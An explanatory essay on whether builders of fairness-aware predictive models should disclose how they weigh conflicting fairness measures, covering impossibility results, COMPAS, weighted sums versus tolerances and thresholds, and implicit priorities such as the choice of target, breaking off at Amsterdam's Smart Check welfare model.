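# Should fairness-aware models disclose how they weigh competing fairness objectives?

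## Why fairness measures conflict and someone must set priorities

A fairness-aware model is a predictive model whose builders measure how it treats different groups of people and consider the results when they train or select it. Employers use predictive models to shortlist applicants, banks use them to screen loan applications, and some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Builders compute a fairness measure, which is a number that compares the model's decisions across groups, such as the gap between the rates at which it selects men and women. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, and in most realistic cases no model can do well on all of them at once, so someone must decide how much each one counts. People disagree about whether that person or organisation should disclose the decision.

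### Four outcomes and what to count

When a screening tool selects a job applicant, the result is a true positive if the applicant is qualified and a false positive if not. When it rejects an applicant, the result is a false negative if the applicant is qualified and a true negative if not. The common fairness measures all come from the counts of these four outcomes for each group.

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, gives an example in which 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Fifty people in group A are qualified, as are 20 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property in question, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. Suppose the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. It then selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified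 people from group A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group B.

| Rate | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | the selected, out of the whole group | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| True positive rate | the selected, out of the qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Precision | the qualified, out of the selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
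| False discovery rate | the unqualified, out of the selected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False positive rate | the selected, out of the unqualified | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| False positive share | the wrongly selected, out of the whole group | 10 of 100 (10%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |

Each line of the table gives a possible definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the tool misses it by 30 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity as an alternative, which requires equal true positive rates. The tool meets that definition exactly. It also meets predictive parity, which requires equal precision or, equivalently, equal false discovery rates. The tool fails tests of equal false positive rates and equal false positive shares. Amsterdam settled on false positive shares as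 the measure for a welfare-fraud model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Other papers may use different names for the same concepts. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology". Demographic parity, for example, is often called "statistical parity". The word "positive" can also mislead, since it can mean a job offer or a fraud flag. In hiring, a false positive benefits the person who gets it, and the table shows that unqualified people in group A get one four times as often as those in group B. If the same tool picked people for a fraud investigation, those figures would mean that innocent people in group A were four times as likely to be investigated as those in group B.

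The builder could equalise the false positive rates by leaving group A alone and selecting 12 more unqualified people from group B, which would bring both rates to 20%. But precision in group B would then fall to 50%, because only 16 of the 32 people selected would be qualified, and the model would no longer satisfy predictive parity. The false positive shares would also still differ, at 10% in group A and 16% in group B, with group B now having the larger share.

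Demographic parity has a different drawback. If the tool must select 30 people from each group, then even with perfect knowledge of who is qualified, it must select 10 unqualified people from group B, which has only 20 qualified ones, and reject 20 qualified people from group A. Hardt and colleagues criticized the measure partly because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They added that it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, provided the percentages selected match. However, demographic parity needs no record of who was truly qualified, which is often impossible to get. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it for this reason.

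### Why the conflict is mathematical

The trouble in the hiring example is general, and the derivation takes a few lines. Let a group have N members and base rate p, so that it has pN qualified members. If the true positive rate is t, the tool selects tpN of them. If precision is v, every v correct selections come with (1 − v) wrong ones, so the tool makes tpN(1 − v)/v wrong selections. Dividing these by the (1 − p)N unqualified members gives the false positive rate:

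false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove that the measures conflict. If a tool has the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, the last two factors are equal, so the ratio between the false positive rates depends only on the base rates.

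The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because the middle factor is then zero. Such a tool could still reject qualified people. For example, a tool that selected 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A, 16 of the 20 in group B and nobody else would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false positive rates together. However, rejected people would be more likely to be qualified in group A (10 of 60, or 17%) than in group B (4 of 84, or 5%).

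Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied tools that give each person a probability of having some property instead of a yes or no. They imposed three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, meaning that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should turn out to have the property. The average score of people who have the property must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who lack it. They proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the property. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These limits apply however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human judges.

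Demographic parity has a similar conflict with equal true and false positive rates. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). If both of these rates are equal across groups, the selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates match or the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical mortgage lender that, in both of its groups, preselects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so its selection rates are equal but its predictions are worthless.

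A model can satisfy some pairs of fairness measures at once, and who calls it fair can depend on which pair it satisfies. The hiring tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) describes a hypothetical parole tool that satisfies predictive parity and demographic parity. It rates half of the white prisoners and half of the black prisoners high risk, and 90% of those rated high risk in each group go on to reoffend. Yet it wrongly rates as high risk about 17% of the black prisoners who would not reoffend, compared with 10% of the white ones, and it catches 64% of the black reoffenders, compared with 93% of the white ones.

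*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proved that builders cannot satisfy every reasonable critic by adding more measures. Whenever the data of two groups differ at all, even if the base rates are equal, any finite checklist misses some criterion. The proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible criterion, and many such differences would trouble nobody, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. But it does mean that passing a list of tests cannot replace a judgement about which tests matter.

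The argument so far assumes that the base rates are fixed and correct. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that they are fixed, because if people change their behavior in response to a model, the model partly determines the base rates. The recorded rates can also be misleading, as when arrest figures reflect where the police patrol. Adjusting the data may not fix these problems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The traditional measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, which test employers with matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

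The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In 2016 a news investigation, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and appealed to predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables gave this defense some support, since precision was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct. As Chouldechova noted, the base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so roughly equal precision had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.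 Under the identity, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the black reoffenders (72% against 52%).

### From priorities to weights

Mathematics cannot settle that dispute, but the stakes of the decision offer some guidance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a work on technology and law, links the choice of measure to what happens next. It favours equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against one threshold.

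Leben traces the disagreement to moral philosophy. Northpointe's defence fits the view that designers are responsible for the classifications they intend, and that other disparities are side effects. ProPublica's complaint fits a view centred on compensation, which focuses on the people the tool makes worse off without cause. On that view, a punitive tool should have equal false positive rates across groups, and a tool that hands out help should have equal false negative rates. Leben notes the objection that mistakenly releasing dangerous prisoners hurts the public, even if it may not hurt the prisoners. More data about defendants would not settle the disagreement, because the parties differ over whose losses count.

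Builders who care about more than one measure can express such a judgement in numbers. A fairness objective is a measure they try to improve, and a weight is a number for how much one objective counts relative to the others when they rank models or candidates. The original hiring tool has a 15-point gap in false positive rates and no gap in precision, while the version with repaired false positive rates has no gap in those rates and a 30-point gap in precision. If the two weights add up to 1 and the builder picks the version with the smaller weighted total, the builder will keep the original whenever the false positive gap has a weight below two thirds. Builders can also use weights in training. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in the decisions, divide weights among eight fairness measures and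 accuracy.

### What to disclose, and to whom

An employer with such a tool could disclose any of four things: its objectives (here the gaps in false positive rates and in precision), their weights (say 0.7 and 0.3), its reasons for those weights, or the outcomes (as in the table of rates above). The Dutch government's public algorithm register includes a disclosure of outcomes, the statement that Amsterdam's welfare model treated groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

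These disclosures are poor substitutes for one another. The original hiring tool ranks first whether the false positive gap has a weight of 0.1 or 0.6, so its results do not reveal the employer's priorities. The weights alone do not show how many unqualified people the tool selects from either group. Outcome reports can also be incomplete, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that a study reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners need to see.

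Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. People the model is used to judge may want grounds to contest a rejection. The model's users, such as recruiters or judges, need to know how to interpret its output. Regulators can demand the underlying files and check them, and the public, including journalists and researchers, can ask whether the priorities are acceptable at all. An organisation may disclose its priorities to one audience and not another. Under a draft European standard that Napolitano describes, a company would choose and justify a fairness measure for each risk, set its error tolerances before testing, and record these choices in a file for the authorities. A rejected applicant would have no right to know them in advance.

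Weight disclosure here means telling people outside the development team which objectives were used, how much each counted and why. The question is whether an organisation that ranks models or candidates by several fairness objectives should disclose its weights and, if so, to which of the four audiences and with what information about the outcomes.

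## How a change of weights changes the decisions

Builders can use weights to choose among finished models, to train a model, to limit a fairness gap, or to set the score a person needs to be selected. A weight of 0.4 can have a different effect in each of these uses. The choice among finished models is the easiest to follow, because the builder already knows each model's results.

### Choosing among finished models

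Suppose an employer has trained three hiring models and compares how they treat men and women. One objective is a small gap in selection rates (demographic parity), and the other is a small gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity).

| Model | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Model A selects one group far more often than the other, but it gives qualified men and women nearly the same chance. Model B comes close to equal selection rates and treats qualified people less equally. The employer gives the selection-rate gap a weight w between 0 and 1, gives the other gap the remainder, and picks the model with the lowest total:

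total = w × (selection-rate gap) + (1 − w) × (true-positive-rate gap)

*A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for any number of objectives. It picks the model that minimises Σ wᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the model's result on objective i and wᵢ is that objective's weight.

The total is 0.02 + 0.18w for A and 0.10 − 0.05w for B. The two are equal when w is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, so the employer picks A below that weight and B above it. Raising the weight from 0.33 to 0.37 would therefore switch the employer from A to B, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 would not change the result of any application.

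Model C never has the lowest total, whatever the weight. Its total, 0.07 + 0.06w, is lower than A's only if w is above 0.42 and lower than B's only if w is below 0.27. Yet C is a sensible compromise, with a smaller selection-rate gap than A and a smaller true-positive-rate gap than B. All three models are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other available model does better than any of them on one objective without doing worse on another.

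Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained the problem geometrically. On a chart with one gap on each axis, each model is a point, and all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards zero until it touches the last model. The line can reach every part of the frontier only if the frontier is convex, which here means that it bulges towards zero. At model C's selection-rate gap of 0.13, the straight line from A to B passes through a true-positive-rate gap of about 0.057. C's gap is 0.07, which puts it above that line, so no choice of weights selects it.

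Even on a convex frontier, evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced models. As Das and Dennis point out, a weight corresponds to a slope. On a smooth frontier, weight w gives the point where the slope is −w/(1 − w). Where the frontier is nearly straight, a small change of weight moves the choice a long way, and at a sharp bend a large change barely moves it. An employer that gives two objectives "equal weight" will therefore not necessarily end up halfway between them.

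The choice between A and B depends on the scale of the objectives as well as their weights. Normalisation puts objectives on a common scale before weighting them. The employer might do this by dividing each gap by the difference between A and B in that gap, which is 0.15 for selection rates and 0.08 for true positive rates. The choice then switches from A to B at a weight of 0.5. With a declared weight of 0.4, the employer picks B on the raw scale (0.080 against 0.092 for A) but A on the normalised scale (0.68 against 0.88 for B).

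Neither scale is obviously right. The raw gaps are both in percentage points, but of different groups of people. If a group has 100 applicants and 20 of them are qualified, ten points of selection rate are ten people and ten points of true positive rate are two. Normalising by the range of the available models makes the scale depend on which models the builder happened to try. If the builder adds a model D with a selection-rate gap of 0.50 and a true-positive-rate gap of 0.10, nobody would choose it, since B is better on one gap and equal on the other. But D triples the range of the selection-rate gap, which moves the switching point between A and B from 0.5 to 0.75. An employer with a weight of 0.6 would then choose A instead of B.

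The choice of model also depends on how the objectives are combined. Some builders minimise the largest weighted gap instead of the sum, a method called Chebyshev scalarisation. When the gaps are divided by 0.15 and 0.08 and given equal weights, this method selects model C, which no weighted sum can select.

An employer could truthfully publish "0.4 on demographic parity and 0.6 on equal opportunity", and an outsider still could not tell which model it had chosen or what it had given up. To interpret the weights, the outsider needs the exact definition and scale of each fairness gap, the rule for combining the gaps, and the results of the models the employer rejected. Anyone who asks people to supply weights has to settle the same things first.

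### Putting weights into training

A builder who puts weights into training may never see the alternatives, because each setting produces a single model. Training is a search for the parameter values that make a number called the loss as small as possible, and normally the loss measures prediction errors. The eight-measure framework of Rahman and colleagues subtracts a reward for fairness:

loss = average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

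Each R is the ratio between the disadvantaged group's results and the advantaged group's, so 1 means parity. The number λ (lambda) sets how much fairness as a whole counts relative to accuracy. At each step, the program calculates which small change in the parameters would reduce the loss, and a larger weight on a measure shifts that change towards improving it.

The eight measures come from three choices. A measure can compare matched individuals or whole groups. It can treat existing differences in merit as legitimate, and so compare only people of similar merit, or treat those differences as the result of systemic disadvantage. It can cover everybody or only the people who truly have the property in question. Rahman and colleagues trained small neural networks on four public datasets about income, reoffending, medical care and credit. For two of the datasets, they imagined stakeholders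 who favoured different measures, and divided the fairness weight between an individual measure and a group measure. The individual measure compares predictions for similar people who truly have the property, and the group measure compares the average predictions for each group.

| Dataset | Weights (individual / group) | Individual ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
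| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |
| High use of medical care | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| High use of medical care | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| High use of medical care | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

In the medical data, accuracy changes by less than a point, but the individual ratio falls by 0.15, almost twice its fall in the reoffending data. That takes it below 0.8, the usual threshold in the American "80% rule" that inspired the measures. Rahman and colleagues describe the compromises in the medical data as "comparatively mild", which is true of accuracy, but a stakeholder who cared about similar treatment of similar patients might disagree.

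The accuracy on the reoffending data looks suspiciously high. The networks reached about 97% without any fairness term, whereas only about 60% of the people COMPAS rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. The input data may have contained some information about the outcome. If so, these figures illustrate how weights affect decisions but are a poor guide to the trade-offs a court would face.

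A list of the eight weights would also be incomplete without λ, which multiplies each of them in the loss. The compromises in the table used a λ of 3 for reoffending and 2 for medical care, so a weight of 0.5 entered the loss as 1.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. If λ were zero, every set of weights would produce the same model.

Putting more weight on a measure does not always improve it. In a few cases, including COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues found that raising the weight on the group measure close to 1 made both measures worse. They leave the cause for later work, but part of it may be that the loss also includes accuracy. Even if the program finds the best possible solution, moving weight from one measure to another then guarantees only that the measure gaining weight improves relative to the other, so both can get worse if the one that lost weight gets worse by more.

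### Setting a tolerance

An organisation can also set a limit on each gap and ask for the most accurate model that stays within the limits. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write the problem roughly like this:

minimise error(h) subject to gapₖ(h) ≤ εₖ for every fairness measure k

Here h is the model and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. To solve the problem, they turn each limit into a penalty with its own multiplier λₖ:

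error(h) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(h) − εₖ)

Their algorithm treats this as a game. One player looks for the model with the lowest total, and the other raises the multipliers on the limits the model breaks. The players repeat this until neither can gain much by changing its move. The result is a mixture of models, and the program draws one at random for each decision.

The multipliers are weights that the algorithm finds, so nobody has to choose them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that if the problem is convex and the builder knows the right multiplier, using it as a fixed weight leads to the same solution as the tolerance. In other problems there may be no such weight. In the hiring example, an employer that allows a selection-rate gap of at most 0.15 and then minimises the true-positive-rate gap will pick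 model C, which no fixed weight would select.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared the approaches by training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they instead used a multiplier that adjusted during training, they hit the target with 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment. Accuracy was 84% at the target, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. Still, the result shows why it can be hard to infer a priority from a weight, since nearly all the change occurred in a small part of the range.

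Ramirez and colleagues prefer tolerances partly for accountability. A weight "has no meaning on its own", whereas a stated limit is a claim that outsiders can check and dispute. Loosening a limit is a visible change of policy, but lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. The researchers accept that a limit may hold on the training data but fail on new people, and that a penalty suits a preference with no natural cut-off. Competing fairness objectives often have no natural cut-off. Few people could explain why a gap of 0.05 is acceptable and a gap of 0.06 is not, and an employer that publishes the limit still owes applicants a reason for it.

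A tolerance also needs a definition. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, covers a version of the method of Agarwal and colleagues in AI Fairness 360, a widely used software library. It warns that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance the user enters. This is because the method compares each group with the average for everyone, so with a tolerance of 0.05, one group can be 0.05 above the average and the other 0.05 below it. The method also cannot handle predictive parity, because that measure covers only the people the model selects, and they change with every candidate model. Adopting this method therefore rules out one of the main objectives before anyone discusses priorities.

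### Moving the thresholds

Many models give each person a score, and the organisation selects everyone above a threshold. It can leave the model alone and set the threshold afterwards, with the option of a separate one for each group:

select a person from group g if score ≥ τ_g

Without any fairness objective, the best approval threshold follows from the organisation's gains and losses. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a fraction. The numerator is the benefit of a correct refusal plus the cost of a wrong approval. The denominator is the benefits of both kinds of correct decision plus the costs of both kinds of error. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit when a borrower repays, loses 4 when a borrower defaults, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. The threshold is then 4/5, so the lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

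Now let the lender care about equal opportunity as well, and count a gap in true positive rates as a loss of μ (mu) units per applicant for a gap of 100 points. Take two groups of equal size, in which 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, and suppose that group A has the higher true positive rate. Good borrowers from group A are then 25% of all applicants and those from group B are 10%. Approving one more person from group B now brings an extra benefit, since it narrows the gap if that person repays, and approving one from group A brings an extra cost. Working this through gives two thresholds:

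τ_A = 4 / (5 − μ/0.25) and τ_B = 4 / (5 + μ/0.10)

With μ at 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.87 for group A and falls to 0.67 for group B. The lender therefore approves a group B applicant with a 70% chance of repaying but refuses a group A applicant with an 85% chance. The threshold moves further for group B because that group has fewer good borrowers, so each approval changes its true positive rate by more. The formulas hold until the two groups' true positive rates are equal, after which increasing the weight has no further effect.

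This method makes the effect on individuals unusually easy to see. It also requires the lender to use each applicant's group in the decision, which Gupta and colleagues note can raise legal and ethical concerns.

### Looking at the options first

An organisation can search for a model before it states its priorities. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, separates the question of when people state their priorities from whether those priorities guide the search. A weighted loss and a tolerance both guide it, and Champion calls such a search "biased" in a purely technical sense. An unbiased search tries to map the whole Pareto frontier at once by keeping every model that no other model beats.

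With either search method, a committee can set its priorities before or after it sees the results. A builder can run a weighted loss many times with different weights and let the committee choose from the results. A program can also map the frontier without weights and then apply a selection rule that the committee wrote beforehand.

Champion argues that both searches reliably find models on the frontier, so choosing between them depends on other values. A biased search takes fewer resources for a client who knows what it wants and needs one model. An unbiased search maps the frontier more densely, allows finer choices and adapts more easily to new data. The main evidence is a comparison by Liu and Vicente, who predicted people's incomes and tried to reduce disparities. The unbiased method did better on some parts of the frontier for gender, and the biased one did for race. However, Liu and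 Vicente could not compare the methods on non-convex problems because they could not get a good enough frontier from the biased one. "Reliably" should therefore mean only that each search returns some models on the frontier, not all the ones a committee might want.

Champion thinks stating priorities first makes sense for people with clear requirements, and that people without them can learn from seeing the frontier. They might look for a "knee", a bend where a small further gain on one objective would mean a large loss on another.

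Gupta and colleagues built their method around this order. They trained a model to predict outcomes, froze it, and then evaluated many rules for turning its scores into decisions, using five datasets, two of them artificial, that covered credit, hiring and the treatment of sepsis. For each rule they calculated the benefit to the organisation and to each group of people being judged, then plotted the organisation's benefit against a measure of fairness. One version of fairness, which they call egalitarian, minimises the differences between the groups' benefits. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the benefit of the worst-off group.

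On a German credit dataset, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit under the Rawlsian version by using separate rules for each group. Eliminating unfairness under the egalitarian version left it with less than 75%. Two lenders could therefore give "fairness" the same high priority but lose very different amounts of benefit because they defined it differently. Gupta and colleagues also found that some randomness near the threshold often improved the egalitarian trade-offs by filling gaps between the fixed rules. But the researchers chose the values for everyone's gains and losses themselves, and no real stakeholders took part. The study shows that the frontier contains useful information, but it didn't test whether people would choose well from it.

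Robertson and colleagues offer a way to find out which objectives conflict before anyone assigns weights. Their system, ManyFairHPO, searches for models that do well on predictive performance and four fairness measures together. To measure a conflict, they first need a score for a whole frontier. They use hypervolume, which is the size of the region of possible results that the frontier beats, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the "contrast" of measure i with respect to measure j as

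C(i, j) = Hⱼ(frontier found by optimising j) − Hⱼ(frontier found by optimising i)

where Hⱼ is the hypervolume for performance and measure j. A contrast near zero means that builders who aim for i get j almost for free. A large one means that aiming for i sacrifices j, and a negative one means that aiming for i achieves j better than aiming for it directly.

The search covered five datasets and three types of model, and the contrasts depended strongly on the data. On census income data with one type of model, the contrast between equal opportunity and individual fairness, which measures whether similar individuals get similar results, was 0.337. On law school admissions data, individual fairness also conflicted with three group measures, with contrasts from 0.18 to 0.23, but the group measures did not conflict with one another. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can therefore conflict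 in theory even when choosing between them makes little practical difference in a particular dataset.

In a role play that also used the law school data, two imaginary stakeholders, a university and its diversity committee, began with weights of 0.5 on performance and 0.5 on demographic parity. They then compared a model chosen for group fairness, which accepted 13% of Black applicants, with one chosen for individual fairness, which accepted 8%. The group fairness model reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 23 to 18 percentage points, but it also accepted more unqualified Black applicants, and both stakeholders worried that these students would struggle and so reinforce prejudice. They changed the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for the individual fairness measure.

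Publishing only the final weights would misrepresent that decision. They look like a principle the university started from, when they were partly a reaction to what the models did. To explain the decision accurately, the two stakeholders would also have to publish the first weights and the comparison that changed their minds.

If a committee picks directly from a frontier, there may be no weight to publish. Among the three hiring models, choosing B is consistent with any raw weight above 0.35, but choosing C is consistent with none. An employer that chose C and later announced a weight to explain the choice would be making it up. It could instead disclose the models on the frontier, the one it chose, who chose it and why. This would be more useful to most readers than a weight, because they could see that the employer accepted a 0.13 gap in selection rates to avoid a larger gap among qualified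 people. The employer would also have to state which objectives it plotted and which kinds of model it tried, because the frontier is only as complete as that search.

### How stable and how large the trade-offs are

Even a full disclosure describes only one trained model. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so repeating it with the same data, settings and weights can produce different gaps between groups. Robertson and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. They compared ManyFairHPO with the method of Agarwal and colleagues in 24 combinations of dataset, model type and fairness measure, with ten runs for each. In 22 combinations, all ten runs had the same result. In the other two, ManyFairHPO won some runs and neither method was clearly better in the rest. These comparisons are between whole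 frontiers, so they could easily miss changes in a single model.

A small change can reverse a choice. At a raw weight of 0.4, the employer picks B over A because B's total is lower (0.080 against 0.092). If it retrained B and the true-positive-rate gap came out at 0.13 instead of 0.10, B's total would rise to 0.098 and the employer would pick A, even though its priorities hadn't changed. If the test data contained 200 qualified people from each group, six different decisions in one group could account for the larger gap.

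New data can change the results more than a new run can. Gupta and colleagues chose their decision rules on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. For the sepsis patients, with the egalitarian version of fairness and one fixed threshold for everyone, the hypervolume of the frontier fell from 0.97 to 0.16, so most of the good compromises a committee would have seen on the chart did not exist for the next set of patients. With separate thresholds for each group, the hypervolume barely changed.

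In some settings the choice of weights matters less because the trade-offs are small. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with too few resources to help everyone. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San Jose wanted to find dangerous housing, and El Salvador wanted to help 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth programme, which was hypothetical, would assist 1,000 school projects that might miss their funding targets. The unadjusted models had large disparities in true positive rates, from 50% in the jail project to as much as 250% among the students.

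The researchers gave full priority to equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates would match, while keeping the total number of places the same. When they tested the thresholds on later data, disparities shrank considerably, and precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

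Later results are more mixed. Rahman and colleagues raised the group ratio on COMPAS to 0.95 and lost about half a point of accuracy, but on the medical data the best setting for the individual measure lowered accuracy by more than four points. The loss can also depend heavily on how fairness is defined. In the German credit data, it was 2% under one definition and more than 25% under the other.

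Rodolfa and colleagues also tested fairness against accuracy and left the balance between several fairness measures for future work, so their result does not show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can be reconciled with little loss. The lack of conflict between group measures in the law school data is more relevant, but it comes from a single dataset.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that scarcity explains much of their result. When a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the threshold are all likely to need help, so swapping some for others reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger trade-offs in programmes that can help a larger share of people, and in those where the model is much less accurate for one group than for another.

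## Priorities that nobody states as weights

A builder can rank fairness objectives without writing down a weight. An implicit weight is a priority that follows from another design choice, such as what the model predicts or which groups the builder checks. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for model developers, warns that they make "small, often implicit decisions" that affect how much harm a model does. An organisation that promised to disclose its weights could keep that promise without disclosing any of these decisions.

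### The target

Before comparing fairness measures, a builder has to pick a target, the thing the model learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost.

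Race was not among the inputs, and the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to treatment. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Patients with the top 3% of scores were selected automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

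Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above that cut-off. The researchers then simulated a selection without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not change the target. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models with different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the model predicting total cost and 26.7% under the model predicting the number of active chronic conditions.

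That effect is smaller than in the simulation, but it still nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The health model was also less useful for controlling spending, since its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model. By choosing cost, the manufacturer had decided how much finding expensive patients mattered relative to finding sick ones. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. A combined target needs a ratio between its two parts, and a company could publish that ratio.

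An audit that compared predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong with the original model. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits often begin too late, after an institution has chosen its objective, and that an unequal policy can then pass. They want auditors to report who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why the builder thought the target represented the real goal. A hospital that published only its fairness weights would leave out all of this.

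### Accuracy as the only goal

A builder who minimises the average error gives the largest group the most influence, even without stating any priorities, because the average counts each person once. The hospital's data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. In a population with that make-up, one percentage point of error among White patients counts as much as about seven points among Black patients. A model that lowered the error rate by one point for White patients and raised it by six points for Black patients would therefore rank as an improvement.

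Plain accuracy also treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Few people would accept that if a false positive meant a fraud investigation of an innocent person.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to measure fairness, yet its records show that many priorities remained unstated. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

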